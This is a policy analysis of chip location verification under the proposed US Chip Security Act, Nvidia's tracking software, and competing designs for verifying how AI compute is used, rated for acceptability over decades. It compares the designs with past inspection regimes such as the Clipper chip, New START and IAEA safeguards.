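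Cables also take detours and computers need time to respond, which makes the limits looser. The CAIS Action Fund puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). One server using a fibre cable could place a chip within 20 miles only if the whole exchange took about a third of a millisecond. Several servers in different directions can narrow the area further.

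The check shows roughly where a chip is and that it was switched on and connected at the time, but not what it is computing or who is renting it. Chips in Malaysia that a Chinese company uses over the internet would pass, which is why Congress is considering separate limits on remote access. A check accurate only to within 20 miles also could not detect that someone had moved a server across town.

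A chip that doesn't reply to a location check is harder to interpret than one that replies late. It may be broken, in storage, on a network closed to the internet, or smuggled to Shenzhen. Someone has to find out which, often by checking in person.

### The Chip Security Act

Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026), a lobby group that endorsed it. The original House text, *Chip Security Act* (Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, 2025), also states that making chips easier to track could benefit exporters by allowing "increased flexibility in export controls" and larger shipments to more countries.

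The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026 by 42 votes to none, a tally that The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* records. An August 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee (2025) had required a mechanism "that permits location verification". The committee's version instead asks for a reliable way to tell whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, and the Commerce Department would choose among several methods:

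- **Signals.** The chip answers a server, as described above.
- **Facility inspections.** Someone audits or counts the chips at the buyer's approved site.
- **Attestations.** An American company or its subsidiary certifies that it still has secure control of the chips. (This is a statement by a company, not a cryptographic one by the chip.)

The last two would let data centres with closed networks comply. They also mean the law could take effect without any chip reporting its location.

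*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) compares the committee's text with the original. Rehman, a blogger, says she has no legal experience, but she quotes the relevant passages.

| Step | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips need a security mechanism | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Companies must report suspected diversion or tampering | Rule due within 180 days | Rule due within one year |
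| Officials assess stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
| Officials require the stronger mechanisms they judge appropriate | "Shall" | "May", within two years of the assessment |

Under the new timetable, stronger mechanisms might not arrive until four years after the bill becomes law, if at all. Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened the deadlines, which is plausible but unproven. She also points out that the text calls for "periodic" inspections but does not require surprise ones. A smuggler who knew the inspection date could borrow enough servers to fill the empty racks.

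Officials cannot use the bill to require anything that would impair a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and geofencing would stop it working outside a set area. The text quoted by the CAIS Action Fund does not stop a company from installing a kill switch or Congress from requiring one later, although the Fund describes it as a ban on kill switches.

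Foster, one of the location-tracking bill's sponsors, plans a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips, which a system would verify before a chip could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Whoever could refuse the licence could stop the chip from doing useful work. People who fear that a location check would lead to a kill switch can therefore cite Foster's plan.

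### What the industry said in public and in private

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade groups also argued that many data centres have no outside connection, that the technology needed testing on a global scale, and that tracking would make American chips less competitive. The CAIS Action Fund answered that companies could use inspections where signals would not work, and that prototypes already worked on Nvidia's H100 chips. It also complained that the industry opposed deployment while using the lack of deployment as a reason to wait.

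Foster told *MIT Technology Review* on 12 November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had been much more positive in private. He said their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". According to Newsroom America, they put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's questions. Foster is not a neutral witness, but the CAIS Action Fund had already quoted Nvidia as saying that location software was "technically feasible to develop".

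Both accounts could be true. Timing a reply is easy, but it is much harder to get honest replies for years from a chip's owner who can tamper with the hardware and stands to make a lot of money by cheating.

### Nvidia's argument and the Clipper chip

Nvidia set out its objections in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in August 2025. It argued that its chips run medical scanners and air-traffic systems, so a built-in control would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", and anyone who broke the control could attack every machine that had it. It compared a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Nvidia did not object to software that monitors chips with the user's knowledge and consent.

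This is a good argument against remote shutdown but a weaker one against a location check. Nvidia's post doesn't discuss location checks directly, except to say that optional phone-finding software is different from a hardware backdoor.

The precedent Nvidia cited was the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The NSA had designed it to encrypt telephone calls while giving the government a way to listen. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. During a call, the phone sent a coded block of data from which agents with both halves could recover the key to that conversation, though they were supposed to get legal authority first. The encryption method was classified, so most outside experts could not examine it.

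In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a way around the system. The receiving device checked the coded block with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try invented blocks until one passed, then talk over strong encryption that the government could not open. This flaw did not let strangers listen in, so it does not fit well with Nvidia's description of the flaws as a way for malicious people to tamper with the system. Strangers were a danger mainly because they might steal the stored keys.

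In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of respondents opposed the Clipper chip after pollsters described it. Buying phones with the chip was voluntary, few private customers wanted them, and the government gave up on the chip within a few years.

| | Clipper | Location check | Foster's proposed operating licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it gives an outsider | The content of private calls | A chip's rough location | Power to stop a chip being useful |
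| What a thief could do with the keys | Listen to calls | Fake a chip's location | Run smuggled chips, or perhaps disable legal ones |
| Who would have it | Anyone with such a phone | Foreign buyers of advanced chips | Operators of advanced chips |

A location check lacks the feature that made Clipper's encryption backdoor so unpopular, because it gives nobody access to private communications. The CAIS Action Fund adds that the check could be a software update using secure channels already on the chips. But the update would put new code on very valuable machines, and attackers might find a flaw in it.

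The supporters' assurances about control are less convincing. They describe the software as "controlled by the chip's owner", but the owner may be the smuggler. If owners can switch the check off without consequences, it won't catch smugglers, but if switching it off triggers an inspection, owners have little control. Clipper had the same weakness because it relied on people to cooperate with a device meant to be used against them.

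The CAIS Action Fund also says location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of a problem. But Rehman notes that the committee's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of every exported advanced chip's location and user. She wants to require the department to keep these records, partly because they could help verify a future AI treaty. That may be a good use of the records, but it is also function creep, proposed before the records even exist.

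### China's suspicion of American chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with American limits on sales to China. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed that American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that the H20 had either function. Nvidia posted its denial five days later, so it was trying to reassure customers in China as well as persuade politicians in Washington.

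A Reuters report that August made American assurances harder to believe. It said that American authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, placing them in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers. The trackers were separate from the chips, but a Chinese buyer who found one inside a server would probably not care much about that distinction.

If the purpose is to keep chips out of China, Chinese distrust costs Nvidia some sales but does not stop the check from working. But the committee's text covers chips exported to any foreign country, including those that the United States allows Chinese companies to buy. Those companies would have to run American software that reported the chips' location to an American company, and their government would have to believe that it reported nothing else. Foreign buyers had a similar reason to avoid the Clipper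 chip, because the US government would have held the keys.

The distrust would do much more damage to an agreement in which each country monitored the other's AI development. The US government would be no more willing to accept a tracking function designed by Huawei. At Votkinsk, experts from Washington and Moscow needed five days to settle how one X-ray machine would operate, even though they had the machine in front of them. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors, so neither government could be sure that inspecting one had revealed every function.

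### Nvidia makes its own tracking compulsory

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to run its Fleet Intelligence software. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company wants to verify the chips' location and identity and will also keep visiting customers' sites. The software estimates location from server data and signal delays, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). An earlier Tom's Hardware report, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, described monitoring as a condition of official partner status.

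This mostly settles whether rough location checks are feasible, but not how well they resist cheating. The software monitors a little over 100,000 chips, fewer than the central estimate of the number smuggled into China in 2024. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement.

The announcement also changed Nvidia's 2025 position, when it contrasted dangerous hardware controls with optional software that users controlled. Fleet Intelligence is still software, but a neocloud that refuses it may lose its supply of chips. Customers seem willing to accept that condition. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American company with business in Malaysia, told Martin that if the tool helped his customers get approval, "by all means, we're going to do it".

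Rudometkin's customers had a new reason to want help, because that month the Commerce Department had begun to require licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, partly to control remote use. Rudometkin supported action against smugglers but worried about "vilifying an entire region". His honest customers had already passed background checks and now faced more of them.

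Fleet Intelligence may also reveal more than the law would require, because Nvidia built it to monitor the health of chips as well as their location. The CAIS Action Fund rightly argues that a location check is mild compared with collecting data on power use, which could reveal when a company trains its models. That is also a reason to prefer a check that collects only the location. In Germany, Seyfferth (2026), in *Nvidia will KI-Cloud-Anbieter außerhalb der USA zur Standortprüfung seiner Chips verpflichten*, advises companies that rent from neoclouds on what to clarify about the service.

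### Why the bill advanced

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, kept another chip bill out of the annual defence package. The politics changed in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned and returned 11 days later. On 3 December he acknowledged to the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, publicly supported the chip bills for the first time the same day, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, says his was the last approval congressional leaders needed to attach three bills to the defence package: the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would bar sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; and the MATCH Act,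 which would restrict chipmaking equipment.

The final text had not appeared by 4 December, and in remarks his office released on 6 December, Senator Jim Banks was still urging the Senate to pass the measures (IANS, *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now*, 2026). The Chip Security Act was therefore close to becoming law but not yet law. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65% (Marketplace, *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales*, 2026). Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, had argued for leaving them out of the NDAA (*Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, 2026). China had denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*,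 2026).

The scandal helps explain the timing, but the committee had voted 42 to 0 eight months earlier. The bill had several advantages over the 2024 cloud proposal, which would have put duties on thousands of small American web hosts. Advanced AI chips come from a few companies and go to relatively few buyers. Smuggling is also a visible crime, with seized servers and defendants, while the proposed reports on AI training were meant to warn of harms that had not happened yet.

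The bill would also cost the government little. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office estimates that it would need ten more officials and $12 million through 2031. The office also notes that exporters of these chips already need licences, with no presumption of approval. The government can therefore make tracking a condition of a licence that companies want, without searching anyone's premises in the United States.

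Above all, politicians could present tracking as a measure against China. In a survey for the Ronald Reagan Institute, published on the day of Huang's hearing, 57% of Americans supported strict limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and 36% opposed them. The reported questions did not mention tracking, so the survey is evidence of support for restricting China's access to chips, but not necessarily for tracking them.

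The same advantages may make the check less acceptable abroad. It would mostly affect foreign companies, which cannot vote in American elections, while chips that stay in the United States are exempt. If American chips remain much better than the alternatives, buyers will probably accept the check. Foster's operating licence could be harder to pass if it also covered chips inside the United States, because American companies would then need permission to use machines they already owned.

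## AI verification designs compared for acceptability over decades

An agreement to slow AI development would need some check on what chips are computing, because an inspector can't determine that from their location. In 2026 researchers, companies and members of Congress proposed several such checks. Some are close to ordinary bookkeeping, while others depend on cryptography that is still at the prototype stage.

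### Audited compute accounts

AI companies could publish accounts of how they use their chips, much as they publish financial accounts. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose this procedure:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how long. For research jobs, the log also covers the code and data.
2. Staff and AI software sort the jobs into work that makes models more capable and everything else, such as serving customers or safety research.
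3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It explains its method, estimates its error and describes about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capability research.
4. An outside auditor verifies the figures.

A company or a government could then cap the share of computing used for capability research. In the proposal's illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, while the share used to serve customers rises from about a fifth to about half. In a blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, by a year. They think a year would probably not be enough, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

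The two researchers consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company with a 15% cap could be using 21%, two-fifths more than allowed.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for slowing AI needs verified accounts of how companies use their compute. Auditors would have to confirm that the chips they can see are doing what the company claims, and that the company has no others. Lifland wants the accounts to cover everyday research as well as large training runs, because if a rule delays only the large runs, better methods accumulate until an approved run applies them all at once or a rival steals them. The argument is good, but covering everyday research makes verification more intrusive,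 because that research contains most of a company's secrets.

The public would learn only a few percentages every two weeks. The log behind those percentages would contain much more, including customers' conversations with the company's models, except where the company has agreed not to keep them. AI companies already store many of these conversations, but phone companies already had the records that the NSA collected under section 215. An auditor who only needs to know how much computing went to customers would not need the conversations, and a law could keep them out of the log.

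Such accounts need no new hardware. Ansari rates a similar source, cloud companies' billing and usage records, as ready to use now. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies first publish the accounts in the safety frameworks that California law requires, then move them to financial disclosures or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

### Licensed auditors

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. The bill would make the largest AI companies hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department, and the duties it imposes grow with the size of the company.

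| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Publish a safety framework, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that the company follows it |
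| Very large | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Hire a licensed auditor to judge whether the company's framework and safeguards are good enough, with a report at least every six months |

A licensed auditor could see unredacted records, question staff and examine systems, as far as the assessment reasonably required. The company could impose narrow security rules to protect trade secrets, but the auditor's report would have to describe any material limits on access. This resembles managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention, except that the company would not have to provide alternative evidence for what it withheld.

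The auditor would send each report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The public would get a redacted version with a reason for each redaction, and officials could ask for a review of any redaction that looked excessive. A company that refused access could face fines of up to $1 million a day.

An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend development or use of the model. The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage.

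The obvious weakness is that the company hires its own auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned large fees from the energy company Enron and approved its accounts until shortly before Enron collapsed in 2001. The bill would have the Commerce Department revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence, and would have Congress's investigative arm report on auditors' independence every year. But it would protect auditors from nearly all lawsuits if a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe. That would encourage firms to take on the work but weaken their incentive to do it well.

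Licensed audits need only qualified people, not new technology. They would still be slow to start, because the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and companies would have up to a year to hire an auditor after the first suitable one got its licence.

### Evaluators inside the laboratory

An evaluator who works in the laboratory can see more than one who visits. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI companies to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has since begun working with such evaluators and wants a law to require them. His outline also includes risk assessments, outside testing and audits, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and government power over the pace of the most advanced work. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model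 helps build the next one, but he opposes a general pause.

An embedded evaluator would learn nearly as much as the inspectors in AI Frontiers' proposal for whole-lab inspection. Companies might accept an evaluator more easily than those inspectors because the evaluator would not report to a rival government.

Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes a chilly reception for Amodei's plan outside Anthropic. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry gains control of its own regulation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already asked whether AI companies should police themselves, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow.

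The FRONTIER Act's toughest duties would apply only to companies that had spent at least $10 billion. People who complain of regulatory capture often mean that expensive rules protect big companies from small competitors, which is a weak objection to these duties. It may be a better objection to some limits on pace, if those limits let the leaders keep their advantage.

The complaint can also mean that companies will control their inspectors, and the critics have a stronger case here. A voluntary evaluator depends on the company's permission, whereas the Americans at Votkinsk had a treaty right to be there. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission pays its resident inspectors itself and has long limited how many years they can spend at one plant, so that they don't grow too close to its staff. A law could similarly make AI evaluators public employees with fixed terms and the right to report to the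 government without the company's approval.

### Re-running a random sample

Auditors and embedded evaluators see far more than they need to answer a narrow question about computing. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to discuss how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence without unrestricted access to a company's models or machines, according to FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). One method they discussed is to repeat a small part of a company's work and check whether the result is the same.

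1. A device at the edge of the data centre calculates a hash of all the data that goes in or out. A hash is a short number that changes if anyone alters the data, and nobody can practically work backwards from it to the data.
2. The operator submits a list of the work it did, divided into segments.
3. The checker picks some segments at random, and the operator loads the code and data for them onto an isolated machine that both sides trust.
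4. The machine runs those segments again and compares the results with the hashes. It reports only whether they match.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper, deals with the step of recording a cluster's traffic. If the declared work accounts for all the recorded traffic, the checker can be satisfied that the operator did no undeclared work in that cluster. The checker still has to decide whether the declared work was allowed.

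Random sampling can catch false declarations while disclosing very little. If 1% of the declared segments are false, the chance that 300 randomly chosen segments are all true is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Checking 300 segments therefore finds at least one false segment about 95% of the time, whether the full list has 100,000 segments or 100 million.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
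|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 30,000 |

A data centre with 100,000 chips runs 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each segment is one chip-hour, 300 checks would disclose one segment in 240,000. But at 4 × 10^14 operations a second for each chip, 1% of the month's work is about 10^24 operations, which is MIRI's proposed limit for a whole training run. A lower limit would require enough checks to detect cheating when a smaller share of segments is false, but even 30,000 checks would disclose only one segment in 2,400.

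These figures assume that the operator submits its list before the checker chooses the sample, and that a second run reliably distinguishes true segments from false ones. Chips can add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different answers, so the operator needs software that makes its work repeatable. Sampling also cannot reveal a data centre missing from the list.

Honest operators would also sometimes fail. If crashes and clerical errors spoiled 0.1% of an honest company's records, a check of 300 records would find at least one mismatch 26% of the time. A company checked every month could expect to fail about three times a year. An agreement would need a routine way to explain mismatches, or each one could lead to an international accusation.

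Ansari judges that methods for proving how a company trained a model still need research and development. Under one scheme in Ansari's paper, machines that both sides accept as neutral would do the checking, but the two sides would first have to agree on who built them. David (in Somerville), a blogger who says he is not an expert, judged in December that verification tools were not ready (*Recent work on AI workload verification*, 2026). He thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites, and that better tools would allow the data centres to run again.

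### Attestation by secure chips

A verifier could also use evidence from the chips themselves. Some AI chips contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and the chip uses this key to sign a statement about the software it has loaded. In principle, a verifier could learn that a training run stayed below a compute threshold without seeing the model or its data.

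In April 2026 Ansari judged that this method needed research and development before governments could rely on it. The versions on AI chips did not yet work across several chips, while the largest training runs use thousands. Researchers had also repeatedly found flaws in Intel's version for ordinary processors. Ansari proposed that governments accept hardware that reveals tampering, as they do with IAEA safeguards, instead of waiting for tamper-proof hardware.

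Between rivals, trust in the manufacturer may be the bigger problem. China already suspects that Nvidia's chips contain hidden functions, so a signed statement from one would not reassure it much.

A sensor outside the chip avoids some of this distrust. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes using a coil of wire to measure the electric current going to an AI chip. In one test, a program that had learned the pattern of permitted work detected all 188 episodes of disguised training, with a median delay of three seconds. It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, although one alarm is too few to estimate the rate well. Inspectors would also need to supervise the recording of permitted work from which the program learns.

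Both governments could examine a coil that measures electric current far more easily than a chip with billions of transistors. But the coil's readings can show when a company trains its models, so the readings would need to stay inside the data centre, and only alarms would be sent out.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In November 2026 Anthropic and outside researchers released FlashProve, a prototype that uses such proofs to show which model produced a particular answer. The operator first publishes a commitment, a kind of sealed fingerprint of the model's weights, and can then prove that an answer came from that exact model without showing the checker the weights.

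Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports tests on a Meta model with 400 billion parameters.

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Preparing the model | About 39 minutes, once for roughly 16 million requests |
| Proving an answer | About 72 times the normal computing, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of a proof for 1,024 tokens (about 750 words) | About 19 megabytes |
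| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds |

Proving every answer would take an impractical amount of computing, but proving a sample would be enough. If the operator had to prove one answer in 1,000, chosen at random afterwards, its computing would increase by 7% to 9%. At one in 10,000, the increase would be less than 1%. Checking 300 proofs at 17 seconds each would take about an hour and a half.

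Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) suggests that proofs of inference could help verify limits on the pace of AI. For example, they could show that chips declared as serving customers were running the approved model. They can't show how a company trained the model or what its other chips were doing.

FlashProve is unusually open to the people it would check. Anyone can read the code, and the team wrote a second version of the checking program in Lean, software for verifying mathematical proofs. The team warns that its paper, the mathematical description in Lean and the working code may not match exactly, so people still have to compare them by hand. A government that distrusted Anthropic could write its own checking program, which it could not do if the design relied on a secret key inside an American chip.

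### Seven tests

Earlier disputes over inspection suggest seven things to ask about any of these designs.

- **People:** how many people the check affects. The register of company owners would have covered about 32 million companies, and lost nearly all of them soon after it began.
- **Exposure:** what the checker learns beyond the answer. Inspectors at Votkinsk learned the size of a missile, while those in Iraq intercepted the messages of Saddam Hussein's guards.
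- **Equality:** whether everyone bears the same burden. This was what angered West Germans most about the NPT.
- **Openness:** whether the people under inspection can examine the tool. The Soviet Union blocked the CargoScan X-ray machine until both sides had agreed on how it would work.
- **Drift:** how hard it is to widen the use of the check. The NSA stretched section 215 to cover nearly every American's phone calls.
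- **Appeal:** whether somebody neutral can review a demand. Los Angeles lost its hotel-register rule because owners had no such chance.
- **Cheaper computing:** whether the check still works when a dangerous model needs far fewer chips.

None of these tests predicts by itself whether a verification regime will last. Airport screening and the unequal NPT have lasted, while New START, which was equal, collapsed. Passing the tests probably makes a check easier to accept, but people will put up with one that fails several if they are frightened enough or want something in return.

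The ratings below are judgments based on the cases in the last column, and many are open to reasonable disagreement. "Good" always means good for acceptance, so a good rating for drift means the check is hard to widen. "Unsettled" means the design leaves the question to a future law or treaty. The outlook is an overall judgment, not an average of the other ratings.

| Design | People | Exposure | Equality | Openness | Drift | Appeal | Cheaper computing | Outlook over decades | Closest case |
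|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge proofs of a sample | Good | Good | Good | Good | Good | Unsettled | Fair | Good, if the technology matures | Brazil's covered centrifuges |
| Re-running a random sample | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Fair | Unsettled | Fair | Good, if both sides trust the machine | Missiles chosen by inspectors under New START |
| Licensed auditors | Good | Fair | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Poor | Good inside one country | US inspections of drug factories |
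| Audited compute accounts | Fair | Fair | Fair | Good | Poor | Unsettled | Poor | Fair | IAEA audits of nuclear ledgers |
| Location checks | Good | Good | Poor | Fair | Poor | Unsettled | Fair | Fair | The Clipper chip |
| Embedded evaluators | Good | Poor | Fair | Fair | Fair | Unsettled | Poor | Fair | Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants |
| Attestation by secure chips | Good | Fair | Fair | Poor | Poor | Unsettled | Fair | Fair inside one country, poor between rivals | China's suspicion of Nvidia's H20 |
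| Cloud reporting | Fair | Fair | Poor | Good | Poor | Unsettled | Poor | Fair for large AI customers, poor for all foreign ones | The 2024 cloud proposal |
| Whole-lab inspection | Fair | Poor | Good | Fair | Poor | Unsettled | Poor | Poor | UN inspectors in Iraq |
| Monitoring of consumer devices | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor | Poor | Unsettled | Good | Poor | The NSA's phone records |

Zero-knowledge proofs compare well on acceptability because they resemble the inspections at Brazil's enrichment plant, where inspectors weighed and tested uranium without studying the centrifuges. Location checks also reveal little, but the current American bill would apply them only to exported chips, and one of its sponsors already plans to add an operating licence. Whole-lab inspection treats both countries alike, but it would give each government a lot of information that its intelligence agencies wanted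 for other reasons. The same problem made the inspections in Iraq much harder to defend.

Monitoring consumer devices is the only design that would still cover dangerous AI work if people could do that work on ordinary computers, but it performs badly or only fairly on nearly every other criterion.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the extent to which cheaper computing weakens each part of a verification system. It concludes that under a much lower compute threshold, inspectors could still monitor known data centres and track new AI chips, though at greater cost, but could not reliably find hidden chips. It cites the research group Epoch AI, which had located the data centres of only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, though it had traced 15.7 million to their owners. Satellites can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts, enough to power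 roughly 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

The designs at the top of the table therefore depend on others to find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten left out consumer chips and assessed only technical feasibility, so the political difficulties would add to the technical ones they found.

The most acceptable designs for an international agreement are also the least ready. Ansari likewise found that, among 20 ways to govern AI hardware, those that treaties need most are the least mature. Governments that wanted an agreement in 2027 would have to start with inspectors, auditors and shutdowns, and hope that narrower tools arrived before people lost patience. They could write the agreement so that inspectors lose access to a company's records once a tested tool can check the same thing. Otherwise the inspectors and their governments might find reasons to keep that access.

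### Safeguards against drift

A rule that exempts ordinary computers keeps most people out of the system. MIRI's draft treaty does this by starting at 16 advanced chips, even though it is meant to check everything larger as strictly as possible. The FRONTIER Act goes further. Officials could raise its thresholds but not lower them, so only Congress could extend the rules to smaller companies.

The FRONTIER Act would miss dangerous models once better training methods brought them below its threshold. MIRI's draft instead lets officials lower its thresholds immediately, which keeps up with the danger but gives them a power that could eventually reach almost anyone. The FRONTIER Act's approach looks much more likely to keep public support, and it would suit a system that watches the leading companies for early warning, but not a ban.

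**Limits on the use of data.** A law can forbid officials to use inspection records for anything except verification, but a later legislature can change it. In 1942, after the United States entered the Second World War, Congress loosened the confidentiality of census records. The following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in the Washington area.

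A system in which a machine re-runs a segment, reports a match and erases the data is safer because it leaves no records for a later government to demand. The FRONTIER Act relies more on legal protection. Officials could get the auditors' unredacted reports and supporting materials on request, but the public could not obtain them through freedom-of-information law. The companies and auditors would have to keep copies for at least five years, which would help anyone investigating a mistake but also leave valuable secrets for hackers to steal.

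Publishing regular figures on inspections, refusals and violations lets outsiders notice when inspections are overused or neglected. A public quarterly count might have embarrassed the US Commerce Department into finishing its overdue checks on exports to China. The FRONTIER Act would require a yearly report to Congress with combined figures on safety incidents.

Judging performance by counts can also encourage the wrong behavior, as it would if regulators judged banks by how many suspicious-activity reports they filed. An AI inspectorate could publish the share of mismatches that turned out to be real violations, which would be more informative than the number of checks.

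Independent reviewers need access from the beginning and the right to publish their conclusions. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board investigated the NSA's collection of phone records only after a leak.

Review panels also need protection from the government they review. In January 2025, President Trump removed three members of the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which left it without a quorum. The board kept its legal powers but no longer had enough members to use them fully. An international inspectorate could give each country a seat on its review panel, so that no single government could empty it. Members from rival governments might have trouble agreeing, so each would need the right to publish a dissent.

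### The cost of sunset clauses

A sunset clause forces lawmakers to reconsider a power. When section 215 of the Patriot Act was about to expire in 2015, those who wanted to keep the power had to accept reform to get the votes. Without that deadline, Congress might never have ended bulk collection of phone records.

An expiry clause can also end a power that almost everyone wants to keep. In July 2023 the House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to extend a programme of federal inspections to check that high-risk chemical plants were secure against terrorists. One senator blocked a quick vote in the Senate, and the inspections stopped when the programme expired a few days later. Section 215 lapsed in 2020 during a dispute over a different power.

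Even a small risk at each renewal adds up over decades. Suppose lawmakers succeed in renewing a regime 90% of the time.

| Time between renewals | Renewals needed to last 30 years | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 14 | 23% |
| 5 years | 5 | 59% |
| 10 years | 2 | 81% |

The chance of renewal would depend on who held power and whether there had been a recent accident, but requiring frequent renewal is a poor fit for a regime that has to last.

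Lawmakers could apply short sunsets only to the most intrusive powers. For example, the duty to keep compute accounts could be permanent, while the power to place inspectors in a laboratory would expire every few years unless renewed. Lawmakers could also let the regime continue for a year under its narrowest rules if they failed to vote on renewal. This would prevent an accidental lapse, but it would weaken the pressure that produced the 2015 reform, because supporters of the regime could wait instead of negotiating.

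A lapse can do more lasting damage to verification than to most other government programmes. After Iran removed the IAEA's cameras in 2022, the agency could not count the centrifuges Iran had made while the cameras were gone. If an AI agreement lapsed for six months, inspectors would have no hashes of the data centres' traffic for that period and no record of where new chips had gone. When they returned, they could check a company's new work but might never be able to confirm what it had trained during the lapse.
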